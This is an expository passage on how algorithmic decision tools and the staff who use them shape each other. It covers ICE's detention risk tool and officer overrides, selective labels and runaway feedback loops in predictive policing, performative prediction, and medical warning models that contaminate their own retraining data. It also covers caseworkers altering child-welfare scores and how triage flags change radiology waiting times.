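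Supervisors could still set a bond, but in New York they almost stopped doing so. *Declaration of David Hausman* (Hausman, 2020) reports counts from ICE's own spreadsheets, prepared for a lawsuit against the agency. The New York office set 559 bonds in 2014, 45 in 2015 and one in 2016. Some of the fall may reflect different cases, since the number of decisions halved between 2014 and 2015. But even among people whom the tool rated low risk on both measures, the share detained without bond rose from 35% in 2014 to 76% in 2015, then fell to 58% in 2016. The scoring had also changed, so the people rated low risk in 2015 were not quite comparable to those in 2014.

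### Politics, caseload and case mix before the 2016 election

Dissent then grew again while the scoring stayed the same. Under version 6.3, in use from May 2015, the dissent rate rose from about 4% to almost 14% as the November 2016 election approached. One would expect dissent to fall as officers became familiar with the tool, so Koulish and Calvo propose a political explanation. They argue that officers opposed the Obama administration's policies and were more willing to show their opposition near an election.

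Their main evidence is that officers objected mostly to lenient ratings. Under version 6.3 they dissented in 20.3% of cases rated low risk to public safety and 1.7% of those rated high. Koulish and Calvo split this gap into two parts using a standard method, the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition:

D(low) − D(high) = [x(low) − x(high)] × b(high) + x(low) × [b(low) − b(high)]

Here D is the dissent rate, x is the measured features of the cases and offices, and b is how strongly dissent responds to those features. The first part is the gap that would remain if officers responded to low-risk and high-risk cases in the same way. The second part, which Koulish and Calvo call punitive bias, comes from officers responding to the two groups differently. It accounted for 4.7 percentage points of the 14.9-point gap under version 2.3 and 9.9 points of the 18.6-point gap under version 6.3.

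"Bias" is a strong word for this second part, which also includes the effect of anything missing from the data. ICE acknowledged that the tool left out some relevant factors, including threats to national security. An officer who knew of such a factor would have good reason to reject a low rating and no reason to reject a high one.

Koulish and Calvo report that dissent grew within the low-risk group and stayed flat in the high-risk one. A change in case mix could also raise dissent without any change in attitudes, because low-risk cases attract more of it. But if dissent within each group stayed constant, and medium-risk cases are ignored, the low-risk share would have to grow from about 12% to 66% to produce the whole rise. The override rate can also depend on the share of cases in which the law dictates detention, since staff have little to disagree about in those cases. The American Immigration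 Council's *ICE's Computerized Detention Decision-Maker Can't Work Because of Mandatory Detention Laws* explains that this share was large.

Caseload is harder to rule out. Koulish and Calvo expected busy officers to dissent less because a written objection takes time, as Rasmussen's effort gradient also predicts. Yet higher office caseloads were associated with less punitive bias under version 2.3 and more under version 6.3. Under version 6.3, offices also became busier as the election approached (caseload and days remaining had a correlation of −0.85), so a statistical model can hardly separate the two influences. Punitive bias fell in the months after the 2012 election, but staff were also getting used to a new tool then, so that comparison does not settle the matter either.

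The political explanation gets better support from a sudden change after the ICE officers' union endorsed Donald Trump for president on Monday 26 September 2016. Dissent in low-risk cases, which averaged 26% over the surrounding weeks, reached 43.5% on Tuesday and 53.1% on Wednesday. Neither caseload nor habit is likely to change that much in two days. But the spike was brief, and one large group of similar arrests could have contributed to it. The figures also appear to conflict with Koulish and Calvo's regression table, which gives the average dissent rate in low-risk cases over the same 44 days as 7.4%. Politics probably affected some decisions around the endorsement, but it is much less certain that it caused the whole rise over the preceding year and a half.

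### The end of release recommendations

In New York, the override rate in cases with low public safety risk rose from about 15% in February 2017 to almost 40% in May, according to Koulish and Evans. It dropped in June, when an edit stopped the tool from recommending release. They argue the overrides helped cause that edit, as in 2014.

The evidence for that is weaker than in 2014, when a memo stated the aim. In February 2017 the head of the Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent department, told officers to treat all immigration violations alike. Agents then arrested more low-risk people, and officers had a new reason to detain them while the tool still followed the old priorities. The new policy could have caused both the overrides and the edit, without one causing the other.

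The effect of the edit is clearer. Hausman used a regression discontinuity in time, which compares decisions just before and just after a date, in this case 5 June 2017, on the assumption that the cases did not change suddenly. The share of decisions that led to release, outright or on bond, fell from around 10% to around 5%. The new version also left decisions to supervisors two-thirds less often and recommended detention in more than nine out of ten cases.

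The tool now recommended detention for many more people, but officers overrode that recommendation only slightly more often than before. When officers did choose release, supervisors became more likely to overrule them and restore the tool's recommendation, so escalation gave people less protection against it.

The officers had overridden most recommendations to release, so simple automation bias does not explain why they followed the new recommendations. They may have already preferred detention, or they may have taken the edit as an instruction from management. Hausman suggests that the officers' lack of independence may explain why they followed recommendations to detain more closely than judges in bail cases do.

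Hausman's design provides good evidence that something changed on that date, but it cannot separate the effects of changes that began together. ICE altered the flight scores as well as the recommendations. The ACLU's *ICE Defied Court Orders, Maintained Secret No-Release Policy* says the tool also began to treat many people as high risk regardless of how long they had lived in the country. The measured effect would also include the effect of any instructions that managers gave staff at the same time.

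The New York counts in Hausman's declaration show what happened to overrides for people whom the tool rated low risk for both flight and public safety.

| | 2016 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| People assessed | 113 | 163 |
| Tool recommended release | 82 | 0 |
| Tool left it to the supervisor | 0 | 144 |
| Tool recommended detention | 31 | 19 |
| Detained without bond | 66 | 158 |
| Released | 47 | 5 |
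| Overrides implied by these totals | At least 35 | At most 5 |

In 2016 staff must have overridden at least 35 recommendations to release, or 31% of all these cases. In 2018 they can have overridden the tool in no more than 3% of cases, yet they detained 97% of the people, up from 58% in 2016. The tool made no recommendation for most of these people in 2018, so supervisors could detain them without recording a disagreement.

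### Policy, drift and correction

The 2017 change was a policy decision rather than gradual drift. It began on a single day, and its effect on detention was intended. ICE did not explain the change to the people it detained, and their lawyers and the immigration judges who reviewed their detention did not receive the tool's results. An outsider following monthly detention figures might have mistaken the change for a hardening of staff attitudes. The February 2015 rewrite was also a policy decision, though managers may not have foreseen that supervisors would almost stop setting bonds.

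The January 2014 change is a mixed case. Managers approved the new scores, but the scores copied a pattern that came from thousands of separate decisions and from local rules that differed between offices. Nobody had made it national policy that a single conviction for drug possession made someone a medium risk. The change resembles the approved lengthening of maintenance intervals at Alaska Airlines, except that here the meaning of "low risk" shifted while supervisors' habits may have stayed the same.

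Copying staff decisions can also improve a tool. ICE found the fault in how the tool handled expedited removal through overrides, and correcting it brought the tool into line with the law. The change for drug possession might also have been justified, but only evidence about later conduct could show that, and the selective labels problem would make such evidence incomplete.

The rise in dissent before the 2016 election is the best candidate for drift among the staff themselves. The scoring did not change during that time, and officers were under no known order to object more often. They may still have been responding reasonably to a change in the cases, but nobody has checked a sample of the files to find out.

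### Since 2019

The tool's present design is uncertain because the scoring rules that Evans and Koulish obtained run to October 2016 and Hausman's New York counts end in September 2019. The 2017 version is also in some dispute. Vice's *ICE Modified Its Risk Assessment Software So It Automatically Recommends Detention* quotes a statement that the tool could still make recommendations about bond, but in New York it had made none since February 2015.

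In March 2020 a federal judge ordered the New York office to return to the individual assessments it had made before June 2017, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Velesaca v. Decker*. The parties settled in 2022. Documented's *Settlement Forces ICE to Justify Detaining Immigrants with Disabilities* (2022) reports that ICE disputed the allegations and said it had never had a "No-Release Policy".

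The plaintiffs went back to court in March 2025. They said that the office had released one person and offered bond to nobody between January 2024 and February 2025, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Reported* (2025). A judge later found that the office had not complied with the settlement. Newsday reports that the office released 0.8% of people and set a bond for 0.4% from March 2022 to February 2025. These figures don't cover what the tool recommended, but they suggest that restoring the release recommendation might no longer be enough to bring releases back, since a court order and a settlement had not done so.

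## How decisions change the data the system learns from

When ICE changed its tool's recommendations to match what staff were doing, managers had to write new rules and announce them. A system that learns from its own records can shift toward what staff do without anyone writing a rule, because developers retrain the model on past cases. Those cases reflect whom staff chose to investigate, how they treated those people and what they typed into the form.

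### Outcomes that nobody learns

Suppose a child-protection hotline receives 1,000 reports in a year. Its tool gives 200 of them a high score and 800 a low one, and staff investigate 360.

| | Reports | Investigated | Harm found | Not investigated | Harm among these |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High score | 200 | 160 | 48 | 40 | Unknown |
| Low score | 800 | 200 | 10 | 600 | Unknown |

This example illustrates the selective labels problem because the developers know the outcomes of only 360 reports. Investigators found harm in 5% of the 200 low-scoring reports they investigated. The true rate among all 800 low-scoring reports could be anywhere from 1.25%, if none of the other 600 involved harm, to 76%, if all of them did. Neither extreme is plausible, but the developers cannot narrow the range from the records alone.

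People usually assume that the 600 uninvestigated reports resemble the 200 investigated ones. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) points out that selective labels cause the most trouble when this assumption is false because past decisions depended on factors that also affect the outcome, including some missing from the data. A screener may have sent an investigator because the caller sounded frightened. The investigated reports would then involve harm more often than others with the same score. If only 1% of the 600 involved harm, the true rate for low-scoring reports would be 2%, rather than the 5% found among the 200.

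The gap in the records can widen over time. Suppose staff follow the score more closely the next year and investigate only 40 of the 800 low-scoring reports. They would expect to find about two cases of harm. Staff would then have found eight fewer harmed children, yet the share of all investigations that find harm would have risen from 16% to 25%, which looks like progress. If a new kind of danger appears in low-scoring families, the developers will have almost no examples of it for the next version of the model.

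Bail tools have the same gap for defendants who stay in jail, and *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that the missing outcomes are the ones these tools try to predict. D'Amour (2025) explains in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that testing a replacement for an existing system is no easier, because the test data come from the decisions the new system is supposed to improve. Researchers can avoid the problem in a simulation. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) trained models only on cases that simulated staff had screened in, then scored them against the outcomes of all cases, including those screened out, which no real hotline has.

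### How a small difference can run away

The records become more distorted if they also determine where staff look next. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) works out the consequences for one police officer and two neighbourhoods, A and B. The same mathematics would apply to an inspector looking for dirty kitchens or false benefit claims.

Suppose an urn holds one ball for every recorded crime, red for neighbourhood A and black for B. Each morning a police officer draws a ball at random, puts it back and visits the neighbourhood of that colour. If the officer discovers a crime there, they add another ball of the same colour to the urn. Let N be the number of balls and x the share that are red, so that x is also the chance of a visit to A. Let a be the chance that the officer discovers a crime on a visit to A, and b the same chance for B.

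The officer goes to A and finds a crime with probability xa, and the red share then rises by (1 − x)/(N + 1). The officer goes to B and finds a crime with probability (1 − x)b, and the red share then falls by x/(N + 1). On all other days nothing changes. Multiplying each change by its probability and adding the results gives

expected change in x = [xa(1 − x) − (1 − x)bx] / (N + 1) = x(1 − x)(a − b) / (N + 1)

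If a is larger than b, this is positive for every x between 0 and 1, so A's share tends to keep growing until A receives nearly every visit. Ensign and colleagues prove that in the long run this happens with probability 1, however small the difference between a and b. In their example, a visit finds a crime 10% of the time in one neighbourhood and 11% in the other, and the officer ends up going only to the second. They think visits should be proportional to crime, which would mean a split of about 48% to 52%. The officer mistakenly counts crimes per neighbourhood instead of crimes per visit, so a neighbourhood that receives more visits seems to have more crime.

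If the two rates are equal, the expected change in the split is zero, but early chance results affect it permanently. With one ball of each colour at the start, every final split is equally likely, from almost all visits in A to almost all in B.

The "long run" can be very long, however, because the N + 1 in the formula makes each new record matter less as records accumulate. If the urn starts with ten balls of each colour, the police make one visit a day and luck is set aside, the 11% neighbourhood would take nearly 800 years to reach two-thirds of the visits when paired with the 10% one. The theorem therefore does not show that a police force would notice the effect during the life of its software. The runaway is much faster if the crime rates differ more, or if the software keeps N small by discarding old records.

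Ensign and colleagues included both features in a simulation based on Oakland, California. They reused data from an earlier study by Kristian Lum and William Isaac, which combined police records with estimates of drug use from health surveys. The two neighbourhoods with the most police records started with 609 and 379 balls and had an estimated 3.69 and 2.82 drug incidents a day. Each day, every ball had a 1% chance of disappearing. Over 1,000 simulated days, the neighbourhood with more records came to receive all the visits, although it had 56.7% of the pair's estimated drug incidents.

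Police also learn about crimes from residents, whose calls enter the records no matter where the officer is. If these reports and the officer's own discoveries get equal weight, the urn equations give the busiest neighbourhood about 60% of visits instead of all of them. Ensign and colleagues stress that some error remains, though here it is only about three percentage points. The result assumes that residents report crime at its true rate, which they may not.

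The urn model is much simpler than real software, so Ensign and colleagues also simulated a year of patrols using a version of PredPol, a commercial program that treats crimes like earthquakes with aftershocks. The allocation of patrols varied wildly between runs and did not settle at the estimated crime rates. Even many reports from residents did not seem to fix this.

In both simulations, the number of crimes in a neighbourhood did not depend on how often the officer went there. If patrols deter crime, discoveries in A would become rarer as visits increased, which could slow or stop the runaway. Commanders might also send officers to a neglected area because residents complained. The simulations are good evidence that the mechanism works as described, but they do not show that it determined where police patrolled in Oakland.

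### Weighting discoveries by visits

The remedy is to give less weight to discoveries from places that staff visit often. Suppose an officer visits place A 900 times and finds a crime on 11% of those visits, and visits place B 100 times and finds a crime on 10%.

| | Visits | Crimes found | Share of all visits | Crimes found ÷ share of visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 99 | 0.9 | 110 |
| B | 100 | 10 | 0.1 | 100 |

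The raw count makes A look ten times as bad as B, while the weighted count recovers the true ratio of 11 to 10. Survey statisticians have used this method, the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, since 1952 to correct for unequal chances of selection.

Ensign and colleagues use a version that discards some records. If the officer goes to A 90% of the time, the software ignores 90% of the crimes the officer discovers there and 10% of those in B. The chance of adding a red ball becomes xa(1 − x), and that of adding a black one becomes (1 − x)bx. Both contain x(1 − x), so red and black balls are added in the ratio a to b, and the urn settles at the right split. When Ensign and colleagues filtered PredPol's input in this way, its forecasts were still noisy but moved around the correct ratio. An agency could do the same without access to the supplier's code. It would not filter residents' reports, because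 they do not depend on where officers go.

In the table, B's estimate rests on ten crimes, so finding two more or two fewer would change it by a fifth. If B had no visits, the correction wouldn't work at all, because there would be nothing to weight. A hotline that stopped investigating low-scoring reports would have the same problem, and would have to investigate some of them anyway to find out what it was missing.

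It also assumes that officers are equally good at finding crime in both places and equally willing to record it. If they write down every minor offence in A and overlook the same offences in B, the weighted figures will reproduce that difference.

### Predictions that change their own target

The officer in the urn model affects which crimes enter the records, but not how many people commit. In many systems the prediction also changes the outcome. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give the example of a bank that thinks a borrower is likely to default and charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. They call such predictions performative and measure a model's error by its performative risk:

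PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], where Z is drawn from D(θ)

Here θ is the model's settings, Z is one case with its outcome, ℓ is the penalty for a wrong prediction, and E is the average. D(θ) is the collection of cases and outcomes that arises when people act on a model with settings θ. In ordinary machine learning, D is fixed and developers look for the θ that fits it best, whereas in performative prediction, changing θ also changes the data.

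Developers who retrain regularly fit each new model to data that the previous one helped to produce. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a stable point, where retraining gives back the same model, if a small change in the model causes only a small change in the data and the penalty for prediction errors has certain mathematical properties. Without these conditions, retraining may never reach a stable point.

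A model can be stable under retraining and still do harm. Suppose 16% of a group of borrowers would default at the normal interest rate, and the bank's response to its own forecast adds one-fifth of the predicted default rate to the actual rate. A forecast of 16% then leads to a default rate of 19.2%. A model retrained on that result predicts 19.2%, which leads to 19.84%, and with further retraining both rates settle at 20%. The forecast is then accurate and retraining no longer changes it, but a fifth of the defaults happen because of the bank's response to the forecast.

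*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) reports a simulation of a recommendation system in which each decision raised or lowered the chance of a positive outcome by 20%. The model had no bias at the start. Its errors stopped growing after about 10,000 steps. By then it overestimated outcomes for one group by about 0.2 and underestimated them for the other by about the same amount, compared with what they would have been without its influence.

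A recent theoretical result is more encouraging. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, assumes that outcomes depend partly on something the model cannot affect, such as the real quality of a video, and partly on the model's own prediction. Each round of retraining then gives

next prediction = (α × stable signal + β × current prediction) / (1 + δ)

The stable signal has strength α, and the feedback has strength β. Developers choose δ, a penalty that holds predictions down. Suppose α times the stable signal equals 1 for some case and β is 2. Without a penalty, predictions that start at 0 go to 1, 3, 7 and 15 and keep growing. With δ set at 4, they go to 0.2, 0.28 and 0.312 and settle at one-third. Hardt proves that when β is positive, a large enough penalty always makes predictions settle, even if the feedback is far stronger than the signal.

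The predictions settle at values that are too high or too low, but they still rank cases correctly, which is enough for a system that only uses the ranking. An agency with a fixed cut-off would have to reset it. If feedback is stronger for some kinds of case than for others, the ranking can be wrong too.

Hardt's result is compatible with the runaway urn because it assumes that developers keep seeing outcomes for every kind of case, and its proof uses averages over a whole population instead of a limited sample. In the urn, neighbourhood B gradually disappears from the records. For an agency that learns outcomes only by investigating, no longer seeing outcomes for some cases may therefore be a harder problem than strong feedback.

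### Warnings that prevent what they predict

Medical warnings are meant to change outcomes. Suppose a hospital's tool flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would deteriorate if nobody acted. Doctors respond to the warnings and prevent half of these cases. In the hospital's records, only 20 of the 100 flagged patients deteriorated, so the tool appears to have overestimated the risk, although its predictions are no less accurate than before.

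Retraining on these records can undo the benefit. The new model estimates a risk of 20% for the same kind of patient. If the hospital shows a warning only above 30%, doctors no longer get warnings and 40 patients deteriorate again. The next retraining would bring the warnings back. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a negative feedback loop, in which a model's success makes its later versions less effective.

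They contrast it with a self-fulfilling loop. In their hypothetical example, a hospital offers ECMO, in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients whose predicted chance of survival is at least 10%. The model predicts a 9% chance for a patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant. Such patients do not receive ECMO, so more of them die, and the retrained model puts their chance at 0%. If ECMO improved enough to save them, the hospital would never find out.

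Statisticians use the term "naive updating" for retraining a score on people whose care it has already influenced, without accounting for that influence. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) considers a score that estimates each patient's risk of an emergency hospital admission in the coming year. If doctors use it in January to change drug doses or treat high blood pressure, the year's admissions reflect both the patients' original risk and the doctors' response. *Holdouts set for safe predictive model updating* (2022) argues that this bias is inevitable when a score guides treatment in a complex system, unless developers set aside a group of people for whom nobody uses the score.

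The same effect can make a tool's success look like model drift. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated a tool whose real accuracy stayed the same while doctors treated more of the patients it flagged. When the share of patients treated rose by 16 percentage points, the tool's apparent sensitivity (the share of bad outcomes it flags) was off by about 40%, and its apparent positive predictive value (the share of flagged patients who have the bad outcome) was off by about 65%. A hospital that trusted these figures might replace a tool that was preventing bad outcomes.

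Ansari and colleagues propose adding back the outcomes that treatment prevented:

corrected predictive value = observed predictive value − CE / P(A)

P(A) is the share of patients whom the tool flags, and CE is how much the tool changes the overall rate of bad outcomes. In the example above, the observed value is 0.20, P(A) is 0.10 and CE is −0.02, because the warnings saved 20 patients in 1,000. The corrected value is 0.40, which is the true value. In a simulation the researchers know how many bad outcomes treatment prevented, but a hospital has to estimate that number by comparing treated and untreated patients, and it cannot be sure it has measured every difference between them.

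Override logs can help explain why a tool seems to be getting worse. Balcarcel and colleagues suggest measuring how consistently clinicians follow its recommendations. If clinicians act on nearly every warning, successful treatment is a plausible reason for the apparent decline. If they dismiss nearly every warning, as in many of the hospital logs, treatment prompted by the tool cannot explain much of it.

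### How much retraining damages a model

*Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models* (2023) provides the largest set of numbers, from a simulation based on 130,000 intensive-care admissions in New York and Boston. The researchers changed the outcomes in real patient records as if clinicians had acted on a model's predictions, then trained or retrained models on the altered records. When they measured specificity (the share of patients without the bad outcome whom a model leaves unflagged), they set each model to catch 90% of the bad outcomes.

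| Simulated situation | Result |
|---|---|
| Developers retrain a model that predicts death once | It loses 9–39% of its specificity |
| Developers build a model that predicts death after the hospital has started using one for kidney injury | The new model loses 8–15% of its specificity |
| The hospital starts using both models together | Each reduces the other's effective accuracy by 1–28% |

The ranges are wide because the researchers tried different assumptions about how often clinicians followed the model and how well the treatment worked. Hospitals seldom know either figure in advance. No updating method kept the models accurate in every situation. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports that the researchers advised developers to simulate their updating plan at each hospital and to record when predictions influenced care. The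 results for pairs of models mean that a hospital can make a model less accurate without retraining it, by introducing another model that changes the same patients' outcomes.

The damage may not show up in the AUC, a measure of accuracy that developers often report. The AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who has the outcome than to one who does not. *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* found that the AUC was misleading when a feedback loop was present and that the false alarm rate was more reliable. It also found that continuously updated models were more vulnerable to the loop than models refitted to all the data, old and new.

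Avoiding retraining altogether can also make predictions worse. In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, researchers trained a model on emergency-department records from 2016 and 2017 and simulated its use from 2018 to 2023. Its AUC averaged 0.875 without retraining and 0.893 with retraining every six months. The simulated predictions did not affect patients' care, so the study measures the benefit of retraining without the contamination that occurs when a model influences the records it later learns from. A hospital that retrains a model it uses gets both the benefit and the contamination, and the balance depends on how strongly the model affects care.

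*Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment* (Colacci, Adam and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to measuring that effect in a working system. Since October 2020, St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto has used a tool called CHARTwatch to warn staff when a patient on a medical ward may deteriorate. The researchers surveyed clinicians about 100 consecutive warnings and reviewed the patients' charts. Clinicians had already expected deterioration in 36 cases, agreed with the warning in 30 and disagreed in 34. What they did after a warning was associated with whether they agreed with it.

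Colacci and colleagues used these observations to choose realistic values for simulated retraining. In the simulation that most closely matched the hospital, a warning prevented the bad outcome about 10% of the time. The AUC changed by less than 2% at each retraining, though the changes added up over successive rounds. This is much less alarming than the intensive-care simulation, perhaps mainly because the warnings prevented so few bad outcomes. A tool that prevented more of them would contaminate its own data faster.

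These findings come from one hospital and 100 warnings, and the retraining was simulated. The estimate of 10% also depends on judging what would have happened without a warning, which nobody observed. Colacci and colleagues found that removing every patient who had a warning and then did well from the training data might reduce the contamination. But that would remove false alarms as well as patients whom the warning helped. The only patients with a warning left in the data would be those who deteriorated, so the new model might overestimate the risk for similar patients.

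### Staff who change their entries

A model learns from what staff enter about each case as well as from outcomes, and staff often know what an entry will lead to. The psychologist Donald Campbell described the general problem in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976). Campbell's law holds that the more an organisation uses a number to make social decisions, the more pressure people feel to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it was meant to monitor.

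In *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare*, Saxena and Guha (2023) describe this happening at a private non-profit agency in Wisconsin that provides child-welfare services for the state. Over two years, Saxena observed 80 team meetings and interviewed 20 staff, including eight supervisors and five consultants who help to find children permanent homes. Much of their account concerns the Child and Adolescent Needs and Strengths (CANS) questionnaire, whose 104 items cover matters such as a child's behaviour and mental health. Its designers meant it to help the people involved in a case discuss the child's needs. The state also used the answers to calculate which mental-health services a child should receive, what level of foster home the child should live in, and how much to pay the foster parents.

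Caseworkers raised children's scores to increase the payments to foster parents. Sometimes they did so because the basic rate was too low, or because good foster homes were scarce and they feared that foster parents would give the child up. In other cases, foster parents pressured them. One supervisor said that foster parents who had received $1,500 for a previous child treated it as their standard rate and demanded it for the next. New caseworkers learned from experienced ones how to raise a score without attracting attention.

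Staff also altered scores to fit the places available. If the calculation recommended a residential centre and none had room, they changed the answers so that the child could go to a group home or foster family, even one poorly equipped for the child's needs. According to a consultant, staff also raised one child's scores before the holidays to prepare for the severe illness the child had every year around that time, because the questionnaire covered only the previous 30 days.

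Raising the scores before a predictable crisis may describe the child better than an honest answer about a calm month. Saxena and Guha think "repair work" describes the caseworkers' scoring better than "gaming", because they were trying to make a badly fitting tool serve children. But the records become less reliable either way. Staff repeat the assessment every six months, and the payment falls if the child improves. Suppose good care halves a child's difficulties and the caseworker leaves the score unchanged to protect the foster parents' income. A model trained on the records would learn that the placement achieved nothing. Inflated scores also sent other children to services they did not need, so those services would also seem to do little good.

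One worker at Allegheny's hotline described a similar practice, entering fewer allegation types to keep a score down. The Wisconsin case is a clearer example of drift because one generation of staff passed the practice on to the next. However, Saxena and Guha did not count how many scores staff had changed or compare the scores with an independent assessment of the same children. They also chose to interview experienced staff, who were more likely to know about the practice than a random sample would have been.

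### Forms that disagree with case notes

A larger study, *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker*, compared two records of the same families in 2,000 cases from Washington State. Caseworkers had filled in a risk form, the Washington Assessment of Risk Model, and written notes in their own words. Researchers had already turned the notes into numerical ratings for a project published in 2002. The study looked for cases where the notes described a risk and the form recorded none, and for cases where the form recorded at least a moderate risk and the notes indicated none.

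| Risk | Missing from the form, as a share of cases where the notes described it | Present on the form, as a share of cases where the notes indicated none |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe home | 31.5% | 2.7% |
| Economic stress | 27.2% | Not reported |
| No basic resources | 22.6% | 3.7% |
| Child's poor emotional condition | 17.8% | 8.4% |
| Child unable to protect itself | 2.3% | 45.4% |

The two records could differ for good reasons, so these figures are not error rates. The same caseworker usually produced both, and might record sexual abuse on the form because it had happened, but write in the notes that the child was no longer in danger because a parent had stepped in. Some caseworkers also wrote their notes later, when their memory or the family's situation had changed.

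The study shows that developers who use only the form, because it is easier to feed into a model, would miss nearly a third of the unsafe homes that caseworkers described in their notes. It gives one figure for all the cases, so it cannot show whether the form and the notes disagreed more often over time. The mismatches also don't show that anyone altered an entry on purpose.

The study also found that a parent's cooperation with the agency was among the strongest predictors of the overall risk rating. For each additional point of risk a caseworker gave a parent for poor cooperation, the odds of a higher-risk rating rose by about 52%. Since caseworkers supplied both ratings, the association partly reflects how they felt about the family. Counting poor cooperation as risk could also start a feedback loop, because a parent who distrusts the agency after one investigation may cooperate less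 in the next, and the form would record this as greater danger to the child.

### From possible to common

The simulations' precise numbers depend on how often staff act on a prediction and how much difference that makes, and the researchers usually had to assume both. Colacci and colleagues replaced part of this guesswork with observations, and the estimated damage was small. Their result is a reason to doubt the worst simulated figures for tools with little effect on care, though one hospital is not enough to establish a typical value.

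Saxena and Guha's interviews show that staff at one agency altered scores and why, which no simulation could show. They don't show what share of scores staff altered, or whether staff at other agencies do the same. Agencies where a score sets a payment could get a rough answer from their existing records. If scores began to cluster just above the threshold for a higher payment only after the state linked scores to payments, changes in the children would be an unlikely explanation.

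The fieldwork also shows that the mathematical corrections depend on accurate records. Ensign and colleagues' method works if officers record what they find, and Ansari and colleagues' method works if the hospital knows who received treatment and who deteriorated. Weighting cases by how often staff investigate them cannot repair an entry that a caseworker has changed, because the changed entry looks like any other.

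## How ranking cases changes who waits

Even if every record is accurate, a score can affect people by changing the order in which staff reach their cases. A doctor's dismissal of a drug warning is logged as an override, but a case can move down a ranked list without anyone overriding anything, so the delay may go unnoticed unless someone compares waiting times.

### Rules for choosing the next case

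The simplest way to order a queue is first come, first served, in which staff take the case that has waited longest. This ignores urgency, so a patient with a collapsed lung waits behind everyone who arrived earlier with a cough. Under priority order, staff take the most urgent case and use arrival order only to choose between equally urgent ones.

Priority order can cause starvation, in which staff never reach some low-priority cases because more urgent ones keep arriving. Computer scientists, who named the problem, usually deal with it through ageing, which raises a case's priority the longer it waits. Suppose ordinary cases start with no points, urgent cases start with 60, and every case gains one point a minute. An ordinary case then goes ahead of any urgent case that arrives more than an hour after it. Ageing ensures that new arrivals can't keep overtaking a case forever, but it makes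 some urgent cases wait longer. It also can't clear a queue if work arrives faster than staff can do it.

### Waiting times with one reader

Suppose one radiologist, a doctor who interprets scans, works through a list on which software has flagged some scans as possibly urgent. The radiologist always finishes the current scan, then takes the flagged scan that has waited longest. If no scans are flagged, the radiologist takes the one that has waited longest.

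Scans arrive at random, L per hour on average, and the radiologist can read M per hour. Reading times vary at random, with the same average for flagged and unflagged scans. The total load, r = L/M, is the share of the radiologist's time spent reading scans, and the flagged load, f, is the share spent reading flagged ones.

A new scan first has to wait for the radiologist to finish any scan already in progress. The radiologist is busy a fraction r of the time and, when busy, needs another 1/M hours on average. This part of the wait therefore averages

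W0 = r × 1/M = L/M²

A flagged scan also waits for the flagged scans ahead of it. If W1 is the average wait for flagged scans, the ones already in the queue will take f × W1 hours to read, because the average number waiting equals the arrival rate times the average wait. So W1 = W0 + f × W1, which gives

W1 = W0 / (1 − f)

An unflagged scan waits for the scan in progress, for all the flagged and unflagged scans ahead of it, and for any flagged scans that arrive later and overtake it. If W2 is its average wait, then

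W2 = W0 + f × W1 + (r − f) × W2 + f × W2

and solving for W2 gives

W2 = W0 / ((1 − f)(1 − r))

With no flags, every scan waits W0/(1 − r) on average. If nine scans arrive each hour and the radiologist can read ten, r is 0.9 and W0 is 0.09 hours, or 5.4 minutes. These values give the following average waits in minutes.

| | Arrival order | 20% flagged | 50% flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged scans | – | 6.6 | 9.8 |
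| Unflagged scans | – | 65.9 | 98.2 |
| All scans | 54 | 54 | 54 |

The average wait stays at 54 minutes because flags do not give the radiologist any more time. With 20% of scans flagged, each flagged scan waits about 47 minutes less, and each of the others waits about 12 minutes longer.

The share of scans flagged as urgent might gradually rise from 20% to 50% because a supplier made the software more sensitive, or because doctors learned to mark their own patients as urgent. Flagged scans would still wait less than ten minutes, so a manager who monitored only those would see little wrong, even though the wait for unflagged scans would have grown by half.

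Ranking most seriously affects urgent cases that the software misses. When the software flags 20% of cases, a patient whose brain bleed it misses waits ten times as long as one whose bleed it flags, and about 12 minutes longer than if the hospital had no software. When it flags 50%, a patient with a missed bleed waits 44 minutes longer than without the software.

Flagging more scans may still help urgent patients as a group. Suppose the software catches 90% of urgent scans when it flags 20% of the list, and 98% when it flags half. The average wait for urgent scans falls from 12.5 minutes to 11.6, even though the few it still misses wait much longer. A hospital therefore has to decide how much longer it will let missed patients wait in return for missing fewer of them.

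Flagging saves less time when fewer scans arrive. At five scans an hour, the average wait in arrival order is six minutes, and flagging 20% of scans saves the flagged ones less than three minutes on average. Using more detailed models, Thompson, Levine and colleagues (2023) at the US Food and Drug Administration also found, in *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms*, that triage software saves more time in busy, short-staffed departments. They assumed that radiologists break off their current scan as soon as a flagged one arrives, though they acknowledge that some prefer to finish it. In the earlier, busier example with 20% flagged, such interruptions would cut the average wait for flagged scans to about 1.3 minutes and raise it for the others to about 67 minutes.

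If arrivals rise to 11 an hour, the radiologist can no longer keep up, and the backlog grows by about one scan an hour. With 20% of scans flagged, only unflagged scans add to the backlog, and flagged ones still wait less than eight minutes. The department could therefore meet a target for urgent patients while waits for most of its patients keep growing.

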